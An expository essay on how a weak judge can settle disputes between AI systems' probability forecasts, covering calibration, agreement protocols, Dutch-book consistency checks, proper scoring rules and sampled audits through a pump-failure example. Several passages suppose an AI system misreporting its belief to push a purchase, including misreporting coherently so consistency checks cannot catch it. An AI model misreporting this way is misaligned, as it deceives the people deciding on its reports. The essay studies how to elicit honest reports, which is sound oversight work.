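# How a weak judge can settle disputes between AI systems about probabilities

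## The judge's problem: two probabilities and no way to compute either

AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language will give a probability for almost any event, such as an election result, a rise in interest rates, or the breakdown of a machine. Two systems often give different probabilities for the same event. The person who has to act may be unable to work out either number, and must then choose between them, combine them, or set up a process that reveals which is better. Several fields have worked on parts of this problem. Statisticians study how to score forecasts, economists study how to pay for honest ones, philosophers ask when a layperson may reasonably trust one expert over another, and AI safety researchers ask how people could supervise machines more capable than they are.

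Suppose a waterworks is about to install a pump of a new design. System A gives it a 2% chance of failing in its first year, and System B gives it 8%. A standby pump costs $5,000 for the year, and a failure without a standby costs $100,000. The expected loss from going without a standby is $2,000 if A is right and $8,000 if B is right, so the manager should buy the standby only if B is right. The standby is worth buying whenever the probability of failure exceeds the standby's cost divided by the loss from a failure. Here that threshold is 5%, which lies between the two reports. The dispute wouldn't affect the decision if a failure cost less than $62,500, because neither number would justify the standby, or if it cost more than $250,000, because both would. At $100,000 the decision depends on which system the manager follows, and following the wrong one costs an expected $3,000, whichever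 it is.

### What a probability report claims

"2%" could mean that about two in a hundred pumps like this one fail in the first year. It could also describe how strongly A's evidence points towards failure, so that A should think $2 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the pump fails. On either reading, no single outcome can refute the 2%, because one event can refute only a report of 0% or 100%.

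A single event gives some evidence. Suppose the manager thinks A and B are equally likely to have the right number. A failure is four times as probable under B's number as under A's, so it would raise the manager's confidence in B from 50% to 80%. A year without failure is only slightly more probable under A's number (98% against 92%), so it would raise confidence in A from 50% to about 52%. Because a year without failure is by far the likelier result under either number, a manager who waits will probably learn very little.

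A forecast that looks embarrassing afterwards may still have been reasonable. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, human and AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, within the year. AI then solved one. Events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty, so this result alone doesn't show that the forecast was bad. Stronger evidence is that, as Alexander notes, forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year.

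A judge can test whether a system is calibrated over a long series of reports. A system is calibrated if the events to which it gives probability *p* happen about a fraction *p* of the time, so that about eight in a hundred of the events it rates at 8% occur. Calibration is useful but not enough. Suppose half the pumps on the market have a sound seal and fail at a rate of 2%, while the other half have a poor seal and fail at 8%, so that 5% fail overall. A system that reports 5% for every pump is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the manager decide which pumps need a standby, and the expected cost is $5,000 a pump whether the manager buys standbys or not. A system that can distinguish the seals and reports 2% or 8% accordingly is also calibrated. A manager who follows it buys standbys for the pumps with poor seals at $5,000 each and expects to lose $2,000 on each of the others, for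 an average of $3,500 a pump.

The first system lacks discrimination, which means giving different probabilities to cases that turn out differently. (Many papers call this "resolution", a word also used for declaring a question settled.) Calibration and discrimination both affect the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In a standard decomposition, the average score equals calibration error minus discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the outcomes were to begin with.

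Reporting the base rate every time is surprisingly hard to beat. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models on 3,000 settled questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. On the later questions, the constant base rate scored 0.216, where lower is better. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and a small open model did worse than the constant, at 0.234. None of the six could search the web and all are now old, so the scores are no guide to current systems. But newer models with search results still show the gap between calibration and discrimination. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gave four models recorded search results on questions from September 2026. The average of their forecasts was as well calibrated as the market price and varied as widely, but had only about half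 the market's discrimination.

### Error, information and misreporting

The manager is a weak judge, meaning a person or a less capable model that must rule on a question it cannot answer by its own computation or expertise. Weakness is relative to the question, so even a professor of hydraulics is a weak judge of a simulation that would take a century to check by hand. Each system gives the judge a report, which is the probability it states. This may differ from the system's belief, which is the probability it actually holds.

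Two reports can differ because one system has made an honest mistake. Tao and colleagues asked four models whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a certain week. All four had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, but three still gave probabilities between 0.43 and 0.60, when the market probability was 0.06.

The systems may also disagree because they have different information, even if neither has made a mistake. Suppose A knows that the pump passed a strict factory inspection, and 2% of pumps that pass it fail. B knows that the local water is full of grit, and 8% of pumps in gritty water fail. If A reports 2% and B reports 8%, both can be perfectly calibrated. But the manager needs the failure rate for pumps that passed the inspection and run in gritty water, which neither system has reported and which may not lie between 2% and 8%. Missing information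 seems to be the more common problem in practice. In cases where models did much worse than the market, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public facts the models had not seen as to facts they had misread. This ratio is rough because the causes were assigned by an AI model that knew the outcomes.

A system may also misreport, stating a probability other than the one it believes because it gains by doing so. The manager buys a standby whenever the reported probability is above 5%, so a system that believes 3% and gains from the sale has reason to report 8%. Users create the same incentive, even without a bribe, when they punish a system for every failure it did not foresee but never for a standby that stood idle.

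The manager sees only a 2% and an 8%, so these cases look the same, though they need different remedies. A proper scoring rule pays each system so that its expected payment is highest when it reports what it believes. This removes a reason to misreport but supplies no missing facts. Pooling the evidence helps two honest systems, but a dishonest one will choose which evidence to share. Debate, in which the systems attack each other's arguments before the judge, may expose a blunder like the one about the canal, if the judge can recognise it when a system points it out.

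### Goldman's novice and the two experts

Philosophers studied this problem long before it arose with AI systems. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two putative experts contradict each other and who has no opinions in the field, or none they are confident enough to rely on. He asks whether the novice can have good reason to trust one expert more than the other while remaining a novice. He looks at five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two experts' competence (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

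The experts' arguments give a novice limited help, because much of what an expert says is what Goldman calls esoteric: the novice cannot tell whether it is true or how strongly it supports the conclusion. The novice can still see that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman accepts this as an indirect and inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He trusts quickness and smoothness much less, because skilled debaters have them whether or not they are experts. Language models produce fluent rebuttals on demand, so a judge of AI systems should give answered objections even less weight than Goldman does.

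Siding with the majority of experts has a different flaw. If a hundred followers repeat whatever their guru says, their agreement adds no evidence. A second opinion counts as further evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. A manager who consults a third AI system about the pump should worry about this, since the third may have learned from much the same text as the first two. Li and colleagues found that the squared errors of their six models correlated at 0.62 on the later questions. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome increases every sensible forecaster's error, but it is still a reason not to treat six models as six independent sources of evidence.

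Interests are easier for an outsider to discover, and they matter even when nobody lies. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source, because a statement that is esoteric today can become one that anyone can check later. Only an astronomer can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must know something, even if the novice never learns what. Probabilities are harder to check, because at the end of the year everyone can see whether the pump failed, but nobody can see whether 8% was the right number. A novice therefore needs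 a much longer record to tell two good forecasters apart when they give probabilities than when they predict eclipses.

### Five kinds of dispute

How far the judge gets depends on what the world will eventually show. The same pump can give rise to five quite different disputes.

| Kind of dispute | The pump version | What the judge can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases | The waterworks installs 1,000 pumps of this design | A count of failures: about 20 if A is right, about 80 if B is |
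| One outcome, soon | One pump, one year | A failure or none: little evidence alone, but an entry in each system's record |
| One outcome, late | Will the pump fail within 30 years? | Nothing decisive until long after the decision; until then, stand-ins such as early wear |
| No outcome ever | Would the pump have failed if the manager had not replaced its seal? | Nothing, because the replacement removed the test |
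| A computation too large for the judge | In what share of a trillion runs of an agreed simulator does the pump fail? | Any part of the computation the judge can afford, and there is an exact right answer |

Forecasts that can't be checked against an outcome are more common than they seem, because people ask for forecasts in order to act on them, and acting often makes it impossible to check them. If the manager replaces the seal because of B's warning, a year without trouble is no longer evidence against B. Most policy questions have this problem. Only one party wins an election, so nobody observes how the economy would have done under the other.

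Changing the setting can sometimes make an untestable dispute testable. Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tests AI on questions of cause and effect in *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and play on as often as they like, so they can see alternative outcomes that can't be observed in real history. The approach assumes that a system's skill at causal questions, relative to its skill at plain ones, is similar in the game and in the world.

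### Is the judge really the weaker party?

A judge who forecasts better than both systems should ignore them and use their own forecast. Until recently, this was realistic for anyone who could call on expert forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, its running test, mixes questions generated from data series with questions taken from prediction platforms. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions as well. Good Judgment objected, in *Not So Fast*, that the comparison sets improving AI systems against a single round of human forecasts from 2024. Good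 Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound, and the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats.

Contests with fresh human forecasts also point to near-parity. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer of 2026 on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. That margin is well within chance, and it was down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. All 274 bots pooled together did much worse than the ten best, finishing 12 points behind the humans, which supports Goldman's doubts about counting heads. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot held first place in the platform's open summer tournament on 20 August.

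Market prices are harder to beat. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) tested whether forecasters on ForecastBench improve on the recent market price they see for each platform question. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. In the September questions of Tao and colleagues, the market's Brier score was 0.176, better than the models' scores of 0.208 to 0.244, although the traders could use information outside the recorded search results. Where an active market exists, a judge with no skill can therefore do as well as nearly any available AI system by copying the price.

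Human experts may also still be better than AI at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. The researchers Alexander consulted thought top superforecasters were. But nobody trades contracts on one waterworks pump, and Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take several weeks, which is hard to justify for a decision about a $5,000 standby.

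## Establishing what the two systems disagree about

Two systems can report 2% and 8% even when they agree about the pump. The manager should rule this out first, because doing so takes little effort and no engineering knowledge. The systems can then exchange information, and the manager can check each one's answers for contradictions.

### Fixing the question

The question "Will the pump fail in its first year?" can be read in several ways. Suppose System A counts only breakdowns that stop the pump for more than a day, while System B counts every unplanned stop, including a tripped breaker that an operator resets in ten minutes. If 2% of these pumps have a long breakdown in their first year and another 6% have only short stops, then System A's answer of 2% and System B's answer of 8% are both correct. The manager can choose between the readings by asking which kind of failure causes the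 $100,000 loss. If only stops of more than a day cause it, the question should be about those stops, and the answer is 2%.

The deadline can cause the same trouble. Suppose the waterworks installs the pump on 1 October, and A takes "first year" to end on 31 December. At a steady rate of failure, an 8% chance over twelve months is a 2.1% chance over three, so A and B could give different probabilities and still agree about how reliable the pump is.

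The systems may also have used different reference classes, the groups of past cases from which forecasters take their rates. A might look at all the pumps this manufacturer has sold, of which 20 in 1,000 failed in their first year. B might look at the first pumps of other new designs, of which 8 in 100 failed. Both rates are on record, and each system would probably accept the other's if the manager asked. The manager can then ask both systems which group the new pump resembles more, since that is still unsettled. It also helps to ask how many cases each group contains. Eight failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%, a range that includes the manager's 5% threshold.

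A resolution rule states who declares the answer, which record they use, and how to handle awkward cases. For the pump, the rule might be that the answer comes from the maintenance log, that any stop of more than 24 hours counts unless the power supply failed, and that the question is void if the manager removes the pump early. Even on prediction markets, where such rules are routine, people dispute how questions resolved. A weak judge can test a rule by describing borderline cases, such as an operator shutting the pump down for two days as a precaution, and asking each system how it would settle them. If the systems disagree about a case, the rule needs a line covering it.

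The manager should also fix the forecast date and the information both systems may use. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) did this in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* when they tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1. Each question came with a forecast date, a resolution date and resolution criteria, and the criteria overrode the question's wording if the two conflicted. They limited web searches to pages published before the question's release and blocked prediction-market sites, so that the system couldn't look up the outcome or copy a market price.

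### Exchanging numbers and evidence

If a gap remains after these steps, the systems may have different evidence. For example, only A may know about the factory inspection, and only B about the gritty water. Suppose both started with a 4% probability of failure, their prior. The inspection roughly halved the odds for A, giving it an updated probability, or posterior, of 2%. The grit roughly doubled the odds for B, giving it a posterior of 8%. If the two facts are independent evidence about failure, a system that knew both would report about 4%, and the manager wouldn't buy the standby.

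In this case the systems can reach 4% by exchanging only numbers. If A knows that B also started at 4%, A can infer from B's 8% that B has evidence that doubles the odds, even if A doesn't know what the evidence is. B can make the matching inference from A's 2%.

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both posteriors, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their posteriors and trust each other have this common knowledge, so in practice the theorem requires honesty.

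The proof starts with all the situations compatible with what A and B know in common, grouped by the evidence A would have in each. If A's posterior is 2% in every group, the probability of failure across all the situations is 2%. The same situations can also be grouped by B's evidence, and if B's posterior is 8% in every group, the overall probability is 8%. Under a single prior, one set of situations can't have both probabilities.

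Agreement may take several rounds, because a probability alone doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Aumann gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. Someone who has seen one toss land heads should give a probability of 2/3 to heads on the next toss, and so should someone who has seen three heads in four tosses. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two parties with a common prior can come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. Each message needs only two bits, and the number of messages doesn't grow with how much the parties know. To bring A and B within one percentage point of each other nine times out of ten, the formula gives about 100,000 messages, which is manageable for machines. Working out what to send is much harder. Aaronson found a way for parties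 with limited computing power to imitate ideal reasoners, but its running time is exponential in 1/ε⁶, and 1/ε⁶ is a trillion for a margin of one percentage point.

Agreement does not guarantee that the parties have pooled their evidence. Suppose the pump will fail exactly when its seal and shaft come from different production batches, and each part is equally likely to come from either of two batches. A knows the seal's batch and B knows the shaft's. Each reports 50%, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although together they could predict the outcome with certainty. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that agreement does bring accuracy under a condition called rectangle substitutes, which roughly means that each party's evidence becomes less valuable once the other's is known. The pump example is the opposite case, since neither fact is worth anything without the other.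 The manager usually can't tell which case applies, so the systems should exchange their evidence as well as their numbers.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumptions of a common prior and an ideal reasoner with the requirement that both parties be calibrated within the conversation. For example, across all the disputes in which B said 8% and A replied 3%, the event should have happened about 3% of the time, and the same should hold for every other pair of numbers. If both parties meet this condition over a long series of disputes, their estimates come within ε of each other after at most 1/(δε²) rounds in all but a fraction δ of the disputes.

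The bound follows from the squared error of the reports. When a calibrated reply differs from the previous number by more than ε, it lowers the squared error by more than ε² on average. So each round lowers the average error over all disputes by more than δε² while more than a fraction δ of them remain open. That error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below zero, which limits the number of such rounds. By the same argument, the final numbers are more accurate than the first ones. But the guarantee covers a long series of disputes whose outcomes the parties learn, so it offers little assurance about a single pump.

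Language models often fall short of this condition. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models different views of the same maze and let them exchange probabilities for the next move. These probabilities were often no more useful than naming a move. They analyse how such reports can be distorted by too much or too little confidence, and by a pull towards whatever the other party has just said. Correcting the probabilities using cases with known answers consistently improved the models' decisions. Because one system's number can pull the other's towards it, the manager should collect both first reports before either system sees the other's.

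Exchanging reasons seems to help when the systems have something different to contribute. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, let three models review each other's forecasts and reasoning on 202 Metaculus questions. When the models came from three companies and had the same information, log loss, an error measure that punishes confident mistakes heavily, fell by 4%. Three copies of one model gained nothing, even when each had different information, but that information hadn't improved their forecasts to begin with. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, divided a set of more useful documents among three copies of one model. After sharing their reasoning, the copies beat the best alternative methods by 12–18% on the Brier score across 375 Polymarket questions. Most of the gain from discussion disappeared when every copy read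 the same documents.

### What a remaining gap means

If A and B have shared all their evidence and still report 2% and 8%, they may have different priors. Aaronson argues that the common prior is the assumption most at fault when Aumann's theorem fails to describe real disagreements. The manager can check for different priors by asking both systems about a new pump when they know only its type. If the same gap appears, the evidence about the original pump didn't create it.

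One of the systems may instead have failed to work out what the evidence implies. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's judgement may still suspect each other of systematic errors in calculating posterior probabilities. Giving both systems more time is a rough test for this. If a system's probability keeps changing, the system had not finished its calculation when it first answered.

B may instead be misreporting. If B gains from the sale of a standby, it can stay at 8% whatever A presents and say its prior is the reason. Aaronson shows that if the parties are honest and share a prior, then once A has said 2%, A should expect B's next number to be 2% on average. If B hardly moves over many disputes, those two assumptions don't both hold for this pair, but the manager still can't tell whether B is sticking to its own prior or misreporting.

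### Looking for contradictions

The manager can also test each system separately by asking for related probabilities. Suppose B gives 8% to a failure within the year, 5% to a first failure in the first six months, and 5% to a first failure in the second six. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 10%, so the three numbers can't all be right.

A bettor could profit from this without knowing anything about pumps. We can treat each probability as the price at which B will buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. The bettor sells B the two half-year tickets for $5 each, buys the full-year ticket from B for $8, and has $2 left over. If the pump fails, the bettor collects $100 on the full-year ticket and pays B $100 on one of the half-year tickets. If it doesn't fail, no ticket pays, so the bettor keeps the $2 either way.

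A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of stated probabilities is coherent, meaning it fits some probability distribution, if and only if no Dutch book against it exists. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if no Dutch book exists against an AI system's answers, the system can't fail any other test of coherence on those answers. Checking for a Dutch book also doesn't require knowing the outcome, so the manager can do it even for disputes that will never resolve.

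*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten such checks to the models of the time. The table shows five of them, each with the correlation between forecasters' violations and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Pump version | Correlation, questions from forecasting platforms | Correlation, questions from news articles |
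|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Fails" and "does not fail" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | "Fails within a year" and "does not last a year" get the same number | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | Failure within six months is no more probable than failure within a year | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "The seal leaks and the motor burns out" is no more probable than either alone | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | The chance of a leak, times the chance of failure given a leak, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |

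Performance on the conditional check correlated most strongly with accuracy, perhaps because the check is hard to pass without some model of how events depend on each other. Performance on the negation check correlated only weakly with accuracy on the news questions. The sample of forecasters was small, and Paleka and colleagues caution that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed the negation check more than half the time. A failure meant an error at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%.

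Newer models still contradict themselves. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on the next day's return for various stocks. In one especially bad case, a model gave probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges, but 81.67% to the two combined, instead of 78.33%. The guaranteed profit from betting against the worst model was about a hundred times that from betting against the best. Models with more coherent answers also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although some may have seen the outcomes in training.

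How the judge asks its questions greatly affects how incoherent the answers are. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests on one open model, irrelevant remarks could raise incoherence tenfold, and one of the most damaging was a user's comment that their gut feeling was about 70%. Asking about all 14 events in a single query removed nearly all the incoherence. The manager should put each question in a separate session with no shared memory, because a system that sees the questions together can easily make its answers consistent.

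A contradiction proves that at least one number is wrong, but not which one. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that puts 40% on a candidate winning by at least one point and 50% on the same candidate winning by at least five. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. This improves both forecasts if the right numbers are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been correct.

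Their results also show that perfect coherence is weak evidence of accuracy. Two methods of repairing the GPT-5.1 forecasts removed every coherence violation the researchers measured. One changed the forecasts as little as possible to make them consistent, and improved the Brier score by 3%. The other had a language model with no special training reconcile them, and made the score 4% worse. The researchers' own method, a model trained to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts, left some contradictions in place but improved the score by 9%. So when the manager finds a contradiction, asking for the reasoning behind both numbers is better than averaging them.

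Failing these checks should count heavily against a report. If B says 8% for the year but 2% for each half, its answers imply both 8% and 4% for the year. Those lie on opposite sides of the manager's threshold, so B has given no usable number. Passing should count for little, because a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks, as Paleka and colleagues note. A capable system can also misreport coherently. Suppose B knows that the water is clean and believes the probability is 3%, but wants to sell the standby. It can answer every question as it would if the water were full of grit. All its answers then come from a single probability distribution, so no Dutch book against them exists, however many questions the manager asks. To catch B, the manager has to compare its numbers with what happens.

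## Scoring both systems when the outcome will soon be known

When the year ends, the manager can check the maintenance log to see whether the pump failed, then score both reports. The manager should choose the scoring rule at the start, because a system that knows the rule can work out which report has the best expected score. Suppose each system's penalty is the absolute difference between its report and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and no failure as 0. A system that believes the risk is 8% and reports *p* has an expected penalty of 0.08 × (1 − *p*) + 0.92 × *p*, which equals 0.08 + 0.84*p*. This is lowest when the system reports 0%, so a rule that looks fair gives it a reason to hide the risk.

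A proper scoring rule avoids this. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if forecasters cannot raise their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if doing so always lowers it.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Under the Brier score, a system that reports *p* loses (1 − *p*)² if the pump fails and *p*² if it doesn't. If the system believes the chance of failure is *q*, its expected loss is

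*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

Both sides multiply out to *q* − 2*pq* + *p*². The term *q*(1 − *q*) doesn't depend on the report, so the system can only change (*p* − *q*)², which is zero when the report equals the belief. Misreporting therefore raises the expected penalty by the square of the difference between the report and the belief.

If *q* is the true chance, the same equation shows how much an honest mistake adds to the expected loss. If the true chance is 8%, the expected loss is 0.0736 for reporting 8% and 0.0772 for reporting 2%. The difference is 0.0036, the square of A's error of 0.06.

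That gap is small compared with the luck in a single outcome. If the pump survives the year, A loses 0.0004 and B loses 0.0064, so A gets the better score whatever the true chance was. If the pump fails, A loses 0.9604 and B loses 0.8464. So even if B is exactly right, A will get the better score 92% of the time. B does better on average only because its advantage when the pump fails is 19 times A's advantage when the pump survives. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is about 0.033, nine times the expected gap, so the manager needs many outcomes to rank the two systems by score. Even with a single pump, the systems have an incentive to report honestly, because they report before anyone knows the outcome.

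### The log score and the general form

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability a system reported for the outcome that occurred, and its highest possible value is 0. A system that believes the probability is *q* and reports *p* expects a score of *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). The slope with respect to *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only at *p* = *q*, so the log score is strictly proper too. If the true chance of failure is 8%, B's expected score is −0.279 and A's is −0.332.

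The log score helps a judge who must decide how to divide up a question. MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* that it is the only score that gives the same total whether the judge scores independent events separately or together. Suppose B's 8% for the year comes from a steady risk of 4.08% in each half. If the pump survives, B's log score is −0.083 whether the manager asks one question about the year or two about the halves. B's Brier loss would fall from 0.0064 to 0.0033 if the manager asked two questions, even though B's information is the same.

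Two strictly proper rules can also rank two wrong reports differently. If the true chance of failure is 4.5%, A's report of 2% has the better expected Brier score because it is closer than B's 8%, but B has the better expected log score because the log score penalizes errors towards zero more heavily.

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and one recipe produces all of them. Take any strictly convex function *G* on the range from 0 to 1, meaning one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl, and write *G*′ for its slope. The score for a report of *p* is then

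- *G*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*G*′(*p*) if the event happens
- *G*(*p*) − *p* *G*′(*p*) if it doesn't.

The statistician Leonard Savage described this form in 1971, building on earlier work by McCarthy. Gneiting and Raftery proved rigorously that, apart from some irregular cases, a rule is strictly proper if and only if it has this form. Choosing *G*(*p*) = *p*² − *p* gives the Brier score with its sign reversed, and choosing *G*(*p*) = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) gives the log score.

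The recipe works because a system that believes *q* and reports *p* expects a score of *G*(*p*) + (*q* − *p*)*G*′(*p*). On a graph, this is the height at *q* of the straight line that touches the bowl at *p*. That line lies below the bowl everywhere except at *p*, so the system expects the highest score when it reports *q*.

Convexity also means that a system with better information expects a better score. In the earlier market of sound and poor seals, a system that reports 5% for every pump has an average Brier loss of 0.0475. One that inspects the seals and reports 2% or 8% has an average loss of 0.0466. If the manager charges $10,000 times the loss, inspecting saves the system $9 a pump, so it won't inspect if an inspection costs $20. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) raises the same concern about paying for computations, where whoever does the work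 may skip it and return a default answer if a wrong answer costs them little. The manager can fix this by charging more for the same loss.

### Choosing a rule

All strictly proper rules give a system its best expected score when it reports the probability it believes, but they differ in how heavily they penalize particular errors. The table includes the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). For comparison, the table shows this score as a loss by subtracting it from one.

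| Rule | Loss for reporting 2% if the pump fails | Loss for reporting 8% if the pump fails | Largest possible loss | Where a small error costs most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1 | The same everywhere |
| Log | 3.91 | 2.53 | No limit | Near 0% and 100% |
| Spherical | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1 | Near 50% |

The two rules differ most when a confident forecast is wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who reports 99% for an event that doesn't happen, and loses 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score. At 99.9%, the losses would be 0.998 and 6.9. The Brier score therefore barely distinguishes a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a one in a hundred chance from one who gave it a one in a thousand chance, which matters if that outcome is a disaster.

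The manager can choose a score by looking at the decisions that depend on the report. Any reasonably smooth proper score is a weighted sum of the losses from many yes-or-no decisions, each with its own threshold, like the 5% above which the standby is worth buying. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the weights. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, while the log score gives a threshold *c* the weight 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which is about five times as large at 5% as at 50%. For pumps that rarely fail, the log score is closer to what the manager cares about.

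The manager could go further and charge each system whatever its own report would have cost the waterworks. That would be $5,000 for any report above 5%, and $100,000 for a lower report if the pump failed. This rule is proper but not strictly proper. A system that believes the chance of failure is 8% has no reason to report 8% rather than 30%, since the manager would buy the standby either way.

The log score has no lower limit, so if a system reports 0% and the pump fails, its score is minus infinity, and no deposit can cover that. MacKay's university department used log scores for its football forecasting tournament, and some players who staked everything near the end finished with a score of minus infinity.

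*AlphaBet* (2026) shows that the rule is no longer proper if the manager repairs it by putting a floor under the score. Suppose the manager treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when the event happens. A system that believes the chance of failure is 0.05% will then report 0%, because that gets the same score as reporting 0.05% after a failure and a slightly better one after a year without failure.

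Limiting the reports is safer. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) raises any report below one in a million to that figure, and lowers any report above 999,999 in a million to that figure, before computing the log score. Reporting honestly is then still the best choice for any belief inside the range.

The log score can also favor wrong answers when a developer uses it to train a system that chooses its own answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) considers a reward that adds a score for the stated confidence to one point for a correct answer. With the log score, a system that states its confidence accurately gets an expected reward of −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right. It gets 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong if it states 0% confidence, so it would do better to give the wrong answer. With the Brier score, the expected reward is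 the square of the chance of being right, so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward.

Proper scores also depend on the system caring about its average payment and not about risk. Suppose the manager pays $100 times one minus the Brier loss, and the system values money by its square root, so that $100 is worth only twice as much to it as $25. If it believes the chance of failure is 2%, its best report is just under 6%. That report earns it slightly less if the pump keeps working but loses it less if the pump fails, and it leads the manager to buy a standby that isn't needed. The manager can avoid this by offering a fixed prize of $100, which the system wins with probability one minus its Brier loss. The system then wants only the highest chance of winning, which it gets by reporting honestly.

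A bonus for passing a target score distorts reports in a similar way. MacKay warns that a payment is generally not proper unless it rises in proportion to the score. Suppose the manager promises the next contract to whichever system scores better on this pump. B knows that A has reported a 2% chance of failure, but B believes the chance is 8%. Reporting 8% would win B the contract only if the pump fails, while reporting 1% would win it if the pump survives, which B thinks is 92% likely.

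### Scoring a random sample of claims

Checking outcomes can be expensive. Suppose the waterworks has 1,000 pumps at remote sites, and an engineer must visit each one to learn whether it failed. The manager can instead check a random tenth of them and multiply those scores by ten. In general, the manager checks each claim with probability *e*, divides the score by *e* if they check it, and otherwise counts it as zero. On average, the system receives *e* × (score/*e*), which equals the original score. A system that tries to maximize its average score therefore has the same reason to be honest as if the manager checked every claim.

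But the payments become much less predictable. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, show that the variance of the payment is the average squared score divided by *e*, minus the square of the average score, so it grows roughly as 1/*e*. They replayed two tasks in which six AI agents reported their confidence. With *e* at 0.1, the variance was 15 times its full-audit level on one task and 30 times on the other, and the audit checked none of the six agents in more than half of the rounds.

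The manager can limit the increase in variance by paying any fixed fee on every claim and auditing only the loss. Suppose B believes 8%, reports it, and is paid only if a check takes place, earning one minus its Brier loss, divided by the chance of a check, *e*. Cutting *e* from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the variance of B's payment by 159. If B instead receives the fee of 1 on every claim, the variance rises elevenfold and the incentives are the same. But when a check finds a failure, B still loses 8.5 instead of 0.85, so a risk-averse system has more reason to hedge. Infrequent audits therefore work better with a bounded score than with the log score.

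The manager must also draw the sample without looking at the reports, because checking the alarming ones first can reward a system for understating a risk. Suppose the manager checks every report above 5% and none below it, and scores them with the Brier loss. A system whose estimate is 8% then has an expected loss of 0.0736 if it reports 8%, and no loss if it reports 4%.

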